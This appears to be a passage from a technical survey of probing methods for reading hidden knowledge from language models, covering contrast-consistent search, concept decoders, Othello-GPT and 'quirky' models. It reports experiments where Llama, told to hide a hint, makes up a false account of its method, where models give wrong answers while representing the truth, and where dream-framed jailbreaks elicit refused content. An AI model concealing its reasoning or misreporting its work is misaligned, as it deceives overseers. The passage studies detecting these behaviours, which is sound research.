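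$$P(\text{yes}\mid h) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i}} = \sigma\Big(\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i}\Big).$$

Statisticians call this marginalising over a hidden variable. Suppose a phrase scores 3 on one of two hidden classes and −2 on the other. The exponentials are 20.1 and 0.1, so the probability of "yes" is 20.2/21.2, or about 95%. Nearly all of that comes from the class with the higher score.

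Let $q_i = e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$ be the share of the "yes" probability that comes from class $i$. The derivative of $\log P(\text{yes}\mid h)$ with respect to $s_i$ is $q_i\,(1-P(\text{yes}\mid h))$. A "yes" example therefore mostly raises the score of whichever class already fits it best. As a result, classes can specialise, but one class can also come to account for all the examples.

To prevent such a takeover, Michael and colleagues added two entropy terms to the ordinary loss:

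$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{yes/no}} + \alpha\big[\log N - H(\mathbb{E}[q])\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[H(q)].$$

The term with $\alpha$ is smallest when the decoder uses all classes equally often across a batch of examples. The term with $\beta$ is smallest when the decoder confidently assigns each example to one class. If $\alpha = \beta$, the two add up to $\alpha(\log N - I)$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the vector and the class. Any confident division of the examples into many groups of similar size therefore makes this sum small, whether or not the groups mean anything.

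### Categories in BERT and ELMo

Michael and colleagues used 32 hidden classes. For named entities, they mixed annotated entities with other noun phrases. For grammatical relations, they mixed pairs of words that depend on each other with pairs that don't. They compared the hidden classes with the annotators' types using an F1 score. A phrase's precision is the share of its class that has the same type, and its recall is the share of its type that is in the same class. F1 combines the averages of the two. Putting every entity into one class gives perfect recall but a precision of 0.13, so F1 is 0.23.

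The table shows the results for BERT-large. The effective number of classes takes their sizes into account, so a class with very few members adds little to it. The annotators' own types have an effective number of 9.7 for entities and 22.9 for relations.

| Decoder | Entities: F1 | Yes-or-no accuracy | Effective classes | Relations: F1 | Yes-or-no accuracy | Effective classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
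| Trained on the types | 0.87 | 94% | 8.6 | 0.84 | 93% | 21.9 |
| Hidden classes, no entropy terms | 0.41 | 96% | 2.9 | 0.18 | 94% | 3.5 |
| Hidden classes, both entropy terms | 0.48 | 88% | 7.0 | 0.22 | 86% | 15.0 |
| A single class | 0.23 | – | 1.0 | 0.11 | – | 1.0 |

With both entropy terms, the decoder closed 39% of the gap between a single class and full supervision on entities, but only 15% on relations. The terms also lowered its yes-or-no accuracy by 8 points on each task. These F1 scores are slightly inflated because Michael and colleagues chose the strength of the entropy terms by comparing the results with the annotators' types, although they never used the types as training labels.

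For their main experiments, Michael and colleagues set $\alpha = \beta = 1.5$, trained each decoder five times and kept the run that agreed best with the others. BERT-large and ELMo both scored 0.50 on entities but did well on different types. People formed a clear class in ELMo (F1 of 0.81) but shared classes with countries and nationalities in BERT (0.48). BERT did better on dates (0.70 versus 0.38) and percentages (0.60 versus 0.28). Neither model's classes matched events, laws or languages, where F1 was 0.03 or lower. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that BERT may lack a class for people because its tokeniser splits rare words, including many names, into pieces.

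On relations, ELMo's classes agreed better with the annotators than BERT's did (0.29 versus 0.19), even though BERT's decoder was more accurate on the yes-or-no question (77% versus 67%). Accuracy on the question is therefore weak evidence that a decoder's classes match those linguists use.

Some of the classes differed from the annotators' types. The annotators separated cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinal ones ("third"), but in both models, numbers up to about seven were grouped with the ordinals and separated from larger numbers. A decoder trained on the annotators' types would not have revealed this grouping, because it would have learned their distinction instead.

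### How much the entropy terms create

A decoder trained on types can succeed by combining weak cues from thousands of coordinates, or by memorising words, as in the control tasks. A hidden-class decoder has no type labels to memorise, so it cannot reproduce an arbitrary typing of words. If its classes match a known type, what distinguishes that type from the others must have been prominent in the vectors, or at least in what the decoder computed from them. Michael and colleagues therefore describe their test as having high specificity but low power. A match is strong evidence, but a category the decoder misses may still be present in the vectors less prominently.

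The entropy terms complicate this argument because they reward the decoder for splitting examples. Without them, however, F1 on entities still rose from 0.23 to 0.41, and adding them raised it by only another 0.07, so most of the agreement with the annotators didn't depend on them. They mainly increased the number of classes, from 2.9 to 7.0.

The terms can also produce many classes where annotators see only one. In the coreference task, all "yes" answers have the same type, but the decoders used the equivalent of 14 to 16 classes. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find fine-grained structure. The decoders could equally be dividing smoothly varying vectors arbitrarily, and we can't tell which from the number of classes.

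As a baseline, they applied the same terms to BERT's context-independent word vectors. These gave an F1 of only 0.26 on entities and the equivalent of 1.6 classes on coreference, so the terms don't produce plausible categories from every input. But this baseline was weak. On grammatical relations, its yes-or-no accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, so the decoder had not learned the task whose answers it was supposed to sort. An untrained network like Zhang and Bowman's would have been a better test.

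### Training by logical consistency

Latent subclass learning still needs someone to answer the yes-or-no question. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a decoder without labels. They wanted to know whether a model represents a statement as true, even when people can't check it. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

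For each question, they write two texts, such as "Is 17 + 25 = 42? Yes" and "Is 17 + 25 = 42? No", and record the model's vector for each. An obvious difference between the two vectors is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, they subtract the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors, and likewise for "No". A linear decoder then turns the two vectors into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the texts are true, and training minimises

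$$\big(p^+ + p^- - 1\big)^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2.$$

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to one. The decoder could satisfy it by always answering 50%, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. The loss does not determine which of the two resulting groups of questions has "Yes" as its answer. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose the assignment with the higher accuracy, which requires labels, but they also describe a way to choose without them.

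Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the decoder was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were 67.2% accurate, and a logistic regression trained on the labels reached 83.7%. The decoder's accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt as the accuracy of the models' own answers did. Burns and colleagues then put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. The accuracy of the answers given by UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the decoder's went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

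This last result looks like a model representing the truth while giving false answers, but the unusual prompt may have disrupted the model's output without making it imitate the errors. Burns and colleagues note that the model behaved similarly when the preceding questions had correct answers. The decoder's robustness also depended on which vectors they used. The 83.8% came from vectors in the part of UnifiedQA that processes the input. With vectors from the part that generates the answer, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

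### Other features that satisfy the same objective

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, can have this consistency too. Let $b(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p^+ = b(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - b(q)$. The two probabilities add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero.

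The proof shows that a decoder with these outputs exists. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that a linear decoder could compute them from a real model's vectors, or that training would find such a decoder. A linear decoder needs a coordinate whose sign differs between the two texts of a pair and also flips with the feature. This coordinate encodes the exclusive-or of the feature and the final word, which a model may seem unlikely to represent.

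Subtracting the averages can create such a coordinate. Suppose a coordinate encodes whether the text ends in "positive" or "negative", and does so twice as strongly when "Banana" appears earlier in the text as when "Shed" does.

| Text | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Banana, positive | 2 | 0.5 |
| Shed, positive | 1 | −0.5 |
| Banana, negative | −2 | −0.5 |
| Shed, negative | −1 | 0.5 |

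After subtraction, the coordinate is positive for one text of each pair and negative for the other, and which text is positive depends only on whether the word was "Banana" or "Shed". A decoder that multiplies the coordinate by a large weight has almost no loss and predicts the irrelevant word.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts asking whether a film review was positive. Contrast-consistent search then classified the reviews no better than chance, and many of its 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted the added word perfectly. Two standard methods that ignore logical consistency, principal component analysis and clustering, also mostly found the word. Logistic regression trained on labels still worked well in their experiments,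 so the vectors still contained information about whether the review was positive.

In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The unsupervised decoders predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the decoders might only detect whether two words in the prompt match, since the text repeats "positive" or "negative" at the end. This doesn't explain the results of another experiment, in which the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and left her answer to the final question open. Nearly half of the runs of contrast-consistent search predicted the answer Alice would give about a company. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer.

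Extra rules of logic might exclude "Banana", but they probably wouldn't exclude Alice, since a person's coherent beliefs obey the same rules as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many kinds of people, because this helps predict what those people write. If so, this is the human simulator problem again, and requiring consistency can't solve it.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined which part of the loss accounts for the method's accuracy. On five datasets where the full method reached 87 to 100% accuracy with vectors from Llama 2 7B, the confidence term alone gave 81 to 100% and the consistency term alone gave only 60 to 70%. To give probabilities close to 0 or 1, the decoder needs a direction along which the vectors vary a lot, so the confidence term favours prominent features. A direction along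 which the vectors barely vary can satisfy the consistency term, because both probabilities then stay close to 50%.

They proposed a method that requires both properties at once. For the centred vectors $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ of each pair, it finds the direction $n$ of length one that makes

$$\sum_i (n\cdot x_i^+)(n\cdot x_i^-)$$

as negative as possible. This happens when the two vectors of each pair lie far from zero on opposite sides. The problem has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights, and it also provides a ranking of further directions.

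This ranking explained why contrast-consistent search had averaged only 59% accuracy on COPA, a dataset about choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event. When Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme values along the top direction, they found that it separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. The second direction predicted the right choice with 70% accuracy. So truth, or at least plausibility, was probably among the contrasts in the vectors, but they needed labels to recognise it. Likewise, in latent subclass learning, Michael and colleagues knew that a class stood for people only because annotators had marked the people.

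### Predicting text through a bottleneck

Text also supplies its own labels, since each word can serve as the label for the words before it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, used such labels to train a decoder that answers questions in ordinary English. Since their decoder is itself a large language model, they limited its input. An encoder compresses each vector into a few active "concepts", and the decoder receives only those.

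The model under study was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The encoder takes a vector $a$ of 4,096 numbers from the model's layer 15 and computes

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b).$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ scores the vector on each of 32,768 concepts, TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result back into a vector of the original size. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of additional trainable weights, and it receives $a'$ in place of an ordinary token.

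For training, Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three stretches of 16 tokens. Llama processes the first two stretches, and the encoder compresses Llama's vectors for the second. The decoder then predicts each token of the third stretch from the compressed vectors and the preceding tokens of that stretch. The prediction error trains the encoder and decoder together, so the encoder learns concepts that help to predict text, without anyone specifying them in advance.

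Many concepts dropped out along the way. After 72 million tokens of training, nearly a third of them were no longer among the top 16 for any token. Huang and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\frac{\epsilon}{k}\sum_{i\in I} w_i\cdot a,$$

where $w_i$ is the row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ for concept $i$. For each vector $a$, the set $I$ contains the $k = 500$ inactive concepts that come closest to being active, and the loss moves their rows slightly towards $a$. This kept more than 90% of the concepts in use.

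To measure how interpretable the concepts were, they had a language model describe the texts that activated each of 400 randomly sampled concepts. A second model used each description to predict how active the concept would be on new texts, and more accurate predictions counted as greater interpretability. They also measured coverage of user facts by testing whether the activity of a single concept predicted a given fact, such as marital status. Without the auxiliary loss, interpretability stopped improving between 36 and 72 million tokens and coverage got worse. With it, both improved with more data but began to level off beyond about 100 million tokens.

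Sparse autoencoders, which learn concepts by reconstructing the vector, did not level off. With 50 active at a time, their concepts were less interpretable than the predictive concepts on small amounts of training data but more interpretable on larger amounts. Autoencoder variants trained to preserve the model's predictions also levelled off, so the goal of predicting text is probably the cause. Huang and colleagues suspect that the concepts stop improving because this goal is too easy. The decoder's predictions kept improving throughout, so better predictions do not reliably indicate better concepts.

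### Tests on hidden information

After this training, Huang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user. They trained on 78 attributes and tested on two others, gender and age. In one test example, a system message states that the user is a woman, and the user then asks about brain fog. The decoder receives concepts only from the user's question, which does not say this, but one of the active concepts concerned the word "gender". With enough training, the decoder was about as accurate as LatentQA, a similar decoder that receives the full vectors, like the activation oracles discussed in a later section. Accuracy was poor when a fixed sparse autoencoder replaced the encoder, so the answers depended on what the encoder passed on.

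They then tried three kinds of information that Llama tends not to report when asked.

The first was jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give instructions it would normally refuse to give, for example by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder received concepts from the prompt and had to say what the assistant was thinking about. For the dream prompts, it named the harmful activity 50% of the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. On a prompt that split the activity into three words, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success, so the bottleneck's 16 concepts per token left out information the decoder needed.

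For the second test, Huang and colleagues asked Llama for prime numbers too large for it to have memorised, such as the 9,950th. They gave it the answer as a secret hint and told it to pretend it had worked the answer out. When asked afterwards, Llama usually made up a clever method. The decoder often reported that Llama had used the hint, most reliably without the bottleneck, and LatentQA did nearly as well. With 16 concepts, the decoder had little success until it had been trained on 72 million tokens.

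In the last test, Llama read only the message "Hi." Huang and colleagues added a vector for one of 58 topics, such as oceans or trumpets, to Llama's internal vectors. They had computed each topic's vector from the difference between a short text about the topic and a similar text about something else. Although the decoder was not trained on any altered vectors, it named the topic much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself did.

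### What the bottleneck lets through

A bottleneck of 16 concepts can still pass a lot of information to the decoder. There are about $2^{196}$ ways to choose 16 concepts from 32,768, so the choice alone can convey up to 196 bits per token, not counting how active each concept is. Identifying a token among the roughly 128,000 in Llama's vocabulary takes 17 bits. The encoder has more than enough capacity to pass on the input text, and training encourages this because knowing the last 16 tokens helps to predict the next 16. Many of the concepts seem to stand for particular words. Their descriptions include "purse" or "handbag", "jeans" or "denim", and the names Jeff and Luis. The concepts for these two names were active in an example where the user was male.

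The bottleneck also doesn't limit what the decoder does with the concepts. Hewitt and Liang's rank-10 decoder had only a table of scores after its narrow part, but here an 8-billion-parameter language model follows the bottleneck. If the concepts conveyed only 17 and 25, this decoder could easily add them itself. It is trained to predict the text that actually followed, even where Llama would have predicted something else. Huang and colleagues also tried training it to match Llama's own predictions, but this worked slightly worse.

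This changes how much the three tests can show. The hint was in the user's message, and the decoder received concepts from that message. A decoder that recovered the text could report the hint without any information about how Llama used it. One of LatentQA's answers states that the question gave the answer and quotes the number. Llama's failure to mention the hint is a poor comparison because the hint included an instruction to keep quiet. A fairer baseline would be another language model that reads the message and answers the same question. The jailbreak prompts also contain the harmful activity, at least in pieces. Huang and colleagues gave Llama a transcript of those conversations to comment on as an outsider, and Llama did worse than the decoder on average. But it may have refused to discuss a topic that the decoder had learned to describe.

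The test with added topics avoids this problem, since nothing in "Hi." suggests trumpets. It is good evidence that the decoder can read a topic from a vector. However, the topic vectors came from Llama processing texts about those topics, so the test shows only that the decoder recognises traces of text, not that it can detect reasoning or intentions.

Huang and colleagues argue that the concepts make the decoder's claims checkable, because one can look up which concepts were active. For each of 50 harmful requests that Llama had refused, they asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. About half of the answers mentioned legal liability, although Llama usually cites the user's safety. In 48 of the 50 cases, a strongly active concept had a description that mentioned legal contexts, which they count as independent evidence. But that description lists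 full stops first, and a request such as "Give me instructions to build a bomb." ends with one. One can't tell whether the concept is related to the refusals without knowing how often it is active on harmless requests. The decoder could also have drawn the legal explanation from its training text, which includes many explanations of why companies refuse things.

Huang and colleagues had better support for a claim about arithmetic. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When they asked the decoder what non-numerical concepts the model was considering, about 30% of its answers mentioned times and dates. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. They could also cite an earlier experiment in which Meng and colleagues suppressed neurons related to dates in Llama and found that this corrected the errors.

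## Experiments on models whose hidden variables are known

No one knows what Llama's vectors should contain, so a decoder's output is hard to check. Some researchers therefore train models on text they generate from a known process, such as a robot moving through a grid. The model receives only the text, but the researchers know every hidden variable and can use the values as labels. They can also define a second process that gives the same text a different hidden history, and test whether a decoder can predict that history equally well.

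A known process also lets researchers calculate the best score any decoder could get. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several invented studies. The results differ because of sampling error and real differences between the studies, but the input includes only the size of the sampling error, not of the real differences. Decoders then predicted the studies' total precision, which depends on both. When Garg switched to data dominated by sampling error, the share of variance the decoders explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. This drop does not show that the representation became worse, because the best possible score from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The sampling errors alone, which set the lower limit, explained 0.01 before the switch and 0.09 after. Between these limits, the decoders recovered 78% of the available range before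 the switch and 82% after.

### Programs for a robot in a grid

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a 350-million-parameter language model from scratch on short programs for a robot in an 8-by-8 grid. Each instruction makes the robot move forward, turn right, turn left, put down a marker or pick one up. For each training text, they drew a random program of 6 to 10 instructions, ran it on five random grids, and wrote out the start and end grids followed by the program. The text never included a grid from the middle of a run. Given new start and end grids, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

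Jin and Rinard saved the model's vectors after every instruction as it generated each program, and averaged them over the layers. They trained decoders to predict the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The score, a geometric mean of the three accuracies, was 63.2% for a linear decoder, 79.1% for one with one hidden layer and 82.3% for one with two. In the second half of training, these scores rose along with the model's ability to write correct programs.

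They also tried to predict where the robot would be after instructions that the model had not yet written. Two steps ahead, the largest decoder scored 77.3%, slightly better than the 75.6% from using the robot's true current state as the prediction. One step ahead, this baseline did better than the decoder, at 83.9% versus 79.2%. This is only weak evidence that the model plans ahead, and the end grids in the prompt may have helped the decoder.

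The scores for the current state don't prove that the vectors encode that state. The vectors might hold only the start grids and the instructions so far, and the decoder might have learned to carry out the instructions. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. Similarly, a decoder that outputs 42 for "17 + 25" might have done the addition itself. A control task with random labels can't detect the problem in either case.

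### Changing what the instructions mean

Jin and Rinard kept the programs and the vectors but changed the meanings of the instructions. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "move, turn right, move". Under the real rules, the robot ends up one square north and one square east of its start. If the two turns swap meanings, it ends up one square north and one square west. Jin and Rinard re-ran every program under altered rules and trained new decoders to predict the altered states from the original vectors. The decoders should learn either set of meanings about equally well if the vectors held only a record of the instructions, but should learn the real meanings better if the vectors held the robot's state.

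The experiments used two sets of altered rules. One swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right". The other changed the meanings of all five instructions, so that "move" meant turning left, "turn right" meant moving, and the marker instructions meant turning.

| Decoder | Real rules | Turns swapped | Difference | All five changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 53.1 | 10.1 |
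| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 2.3 | 66.7 | 12.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 6.2 |

Decoders always scored higher on the real rules, but the largest decoder still scored 76.1% on rules that the model had never encountered. It must have computed many of those answers itself, unless some answers are common under any rules.

The comparison exposed one misleading result. Early in training, the model wrote very repetitive programs, at one point producing nine "pick up marker" instructions whatever the grids showed. Decoders scored well in this phase because there was little to predict. They scored no better with the original rules than with the swapped ones, as expected if the model had learned nothing about the rules.

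A year later, Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, found two flaws in their baseline. The marker instructions don't affect the robot's position or direction under the real rules, but they do when redefined as turns, so changing all five instructions made the task harder for any decoder. The prompts also included the end grids, which the real rules had produced, and the model wrote its programs to match them. The vectors could therefore fit the real states better even if the model had not computed those states.

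### When a difference credits the model

The rules of the grid world affect a decoder's score through the text used to train the model, the labels used to train the decoder, and the labels used to test the decoder. Only the effect through the model's training text is evidence about the model. To isolate that effect, Jin and Rinard used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through one route.

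Let $M$ be the real rules and $M'$ the altered ones. Let $A(M_0,M_1)$ be the expected accuracy when the model trains on text from rules $M_0$ and the decoder trains and is scored on states from rules $M_1$. The model's contribution is

$$A(M,M) - A(M',M).$$

Both terms use the same decoder labels, so a decoder that simply learned to carry out instructions would do equally well in both. But measuring the second term requires training another language model on text from the altered world. The difference measured in practice,

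$$A(M,M) - A(M,M'),$$

needs only another decoder. Jin and Rinard call $M'$ a valid baseline if it meets two conditions:

$$A(M',M') \ge A(M,M), \qquad A(M,M') \ge A(M',M).$$

The first condition requires the altered world to be at least as easy to decode as the real world when the model and decoder come from the same world. The second requires altered states to be at least as easy to predict from a model of the real world as real states are from a model of the altered world.

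By the second condition, $A(M,M)-A(M',M)$ is at least as large as the measured difference. If the measured difference is positive, so is the model's contribution. The first condition gives the same result with the worlds exchanged, since $A(M',M')-A(M,M')$ is also at least as large as the measured difference. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on which world one treats as real. (The published proof also ranks the two contributions by size, but it does so by substituting $A(M',M)$ for $A(M,M')$ in one line. The main result doesn't need this ranking.)

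Swapping the meanings of two instructions meets both conditions, because the worlds then differ only in which word names which action, and an untrained model has no bias toward either pairing. The decoder's size can affect how large the difference is, but a reliably positive difference supports the conclusion with any decoder. Researchers can therefore use large decoders without assuming they are too weak to learn the task.

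### States that the text fixes and states it leaves open

For the new experiment, the training text for each program had one start grid and one end grid. Jin and Rinard then tested the model on random programs of up to 15 instructions. They put a second copy of the start grid where the end grid would normally go, so that the prompt contained no information about the real rules. In their main altered rules, "turn right" meant "turn left", "turn left" meant "move", and "move" meant "turn right". The marker instructions kept their meanings.

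Jin and Rinard also distinguished between states that the training text showed and states that it didn't. Training programs had 6 to 10 instructions, so the states after 6 to 10 instructions appeared in the text as end grids. They call these states "bound", because the text fixes them. The states after 1 to 5 and after 11 to 15 instructions never appeared, so they call them "free". For example, the text would be equally consistent with a robot that stands still for five instructions and then jumps to the right place.

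| Decoder trained and tested on | Hidden layers | Real rules | Difference | Altered rules (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the text fixes | 1 | about 48% | about 12 | about 36% |
| States the text fixes | 2 | about 51% | about 15 | about 36% |
| States the text leaves open | 1 | about 52% | about 4 | about 48% |
| States the text leaves open | 2 | about 58% | about 7 | about 51% |

The open states had higher scores but smaller differences, so ranking them by raw score would have given the wrong order. One likely reason is that the open states include those after only a few instructions, which a decoder can work out itself. The differences remained positive when decoders were trained on fixed states and tested on open ones, or the reverse. This suggests the model extended the rules to program lengths whose results it had never seen, and represented those states in a similar way.

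Swapping the meanings of "move" and "turn left" gave almost the same differences as the main baseline, but swapping the meanings of the two turns gave differences around zero. Jin and Rinard explain that swapping the turns usually mirrors the robot's path, so the two sets of labels are very similar. A decoder could read the real state and reflect it, so a difference of zero doesn't show that the model failed to learn the states. The zero result also raises a doubt about the 2023 experiment, where the same swap gave differences of 1.7 to 5.9 points. The end grids in the prompt may have produced some or all of those differences.

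A positive difference shows that training on text from these rules helped, but not how much of the calculation the model completed. The vectors might not hold the finished state. Even if the model tracked only how far the robot had turned, the real states would be easier to predict than the altered ones, and the decoder could do the rest of the calculation.

*Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (2023) describes a similar navigation task in which the text includes an instruction in words. The model received the initial layout, the instruction and the actions, and decoders could recover the later layouts from its vectors. The later layouts were easier to recover when the text included the instruction.

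### The board behind a list of Othello moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the state of an Othello board as the hidden variable. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white stones on an 8-by-8 board. A new stone flips any line of the opponent's stones that it traps against another stone of its own colour. The researchers trained an eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "D3, E3". The lists don't include the colours of the stones, and a single move can change the colour of stones placed long before.

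The model's first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. Its error rate was only 0.02% on sequences it had not seen.

They then trained decoders to classify every square as black, white or empty. The table gives the range of error rates over the eight layers.

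| Decoder | Untrained network | Trained Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 20.4–23.1% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4–26.4% | 1.7–11.3% |

The results for the untrained network are close to those from identifying the empty squares and guessing the colours of the rest. A square is empty until someone plays on it, so the list of moves determines which squares are empty. Averaged over a game, about 53% of squares are occupied, and guessing their colours gives an error rate of about 27% across all squares.

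The decoder with a hidden layer therefore learned little about colour from the untrained network. This is some evidence that it did not compute the board itself when it read the trained one. But training might arrange the moves in a form that makes this computation easier, so the decoder, rather than the model, may still have computed the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern.

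Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses the decoded board by editing it. Suppose the decoder reads a white stone on E6. They wanted to change the vector $x$ so that the decoder $p$ would read a board $B'$ with a black stone there and every other square unchanged. They did this by repeatedly taking small steps that reduce the decoder's loss $\mathcal L$ on the new board:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L(p(x),B')}{\partial x},$$

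where $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. They edited the vector at the last move from a middle layer onwards, repeating the edit at each layer because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. They then compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves that it proposed and legal moves that it missed.

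The edit reduced the average number of errors in the model's moves, measured against the changed board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is much harder to explain if the vectors held only a list of moves, because the edit would have had to turn that list into the record of another game, and no legal game leads to these boards.

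### A different choice of labels

Because their linear decoders did so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with the relative labels "mine" and "yours", which avoid the exclusive-or discussed earlier. A linear decoder of the relative labels reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer, compared with 75.0% for a linear decoder of black and white and 98.7% for a nonlinear one.

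The 75.0% is only slightly higher than the score from identifying the empty squares and guessing the colours of the rest. With the wrong labels, the linear decoder recovered almost nothing about colour from a model that represented it nearly perfectly.

The random-encoder baseline of Nanda and colleagues is hard to interpret because its accuracy, 34% to 37%, is well below the 61.8% from guessing the most common state of each square at each move. A properly fitted decoder should do at least as well as that guess, and Li and colleagues got over 70% from an untrained network.

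The new labels also made it possible to edit the model's representation of the board by adding vectors. For each square, the decoder's weights give a direction for "mine", "yours" and "empty". Adding the right direction to the vector at each layer flipped a stone with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction removed a stone with 0.02 errors. This is good evidence that the model uses something close to these directions to produce its moves.

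The model doesn't always compute the whole board before predicting moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the board first became fully readable with the layer at which the model's predicted moves were first all correct. From about the thirtieth move, the predictions were often correct at an earlier layer than the board was readable. The researchers suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the board still worked in late games, with 0.112 errors, so the model seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

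For a fair test with a linear decoder, the researchers therefore had to know the hidden variable and also describe it the way the model encoded it. In Othello, they had few sensible descriptions to try, and an exact record of the board made it easy to see when one worked.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

The hidden variable can also be the correct answer to a question that the model answers incorrectly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight pretrained language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. On addition, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high,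 so he rejects 17 + 25 = 42 and accepts 17 + 25 = 52. On film and product reviews, he counts a review as positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

Mallen and colleagues trained linear decoders on Alice's prompts to predict whether a statement is true. In this training data, the truth and the model's output always agree, so a decoder could learn to report either one. The two differ only on Bob's prompts, much as the translator and the human simulator differ only when a person would be fooled. To make the test harder, they also trained decoders on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For addition, they measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number.

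They expressed the results as the share of a performance gap that a decoder recovers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

A decoder trained to predict Bob's answers set the floor, identifying the truth on his hard questions with an AUROC of 0.53. A decoder trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts set the ceiling, at 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on the vectors for both possible answers to each question, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling when it was trained on Alice's contexts and tested on Bob's. When the test questions were also harder than the training questions, it recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79.

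| Method, trained on Alice's easy questions | Share recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on both answers | 75% |
| Logistic regression on the question | 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search, trained on all questions | 15% |

In the last row, contrast-consistent search did much worse when it was trained on Bob's questions too, even though it doesn't need labels and one might expect the extra questions to help. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, it rarely switched to Bob's answers, although it was less accurate overall.

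Results also varied with the layer and the prompt wording. Decoders on middle layers usually still predicted the true answer, while those on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer where a decoder came close to its best performance on Alice's questions. When they varied the prompt wording on Mistral 7B, the average share recovered across all methods fell from 63% to 41%.

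They also built a detector that learned the usual pattern of decoder outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. The name in the prompt might account for some of that separation. But the detector did worse on three datasets where the model's answers for Bob were similar to its answers for Alice, so it probably detected more than the name.

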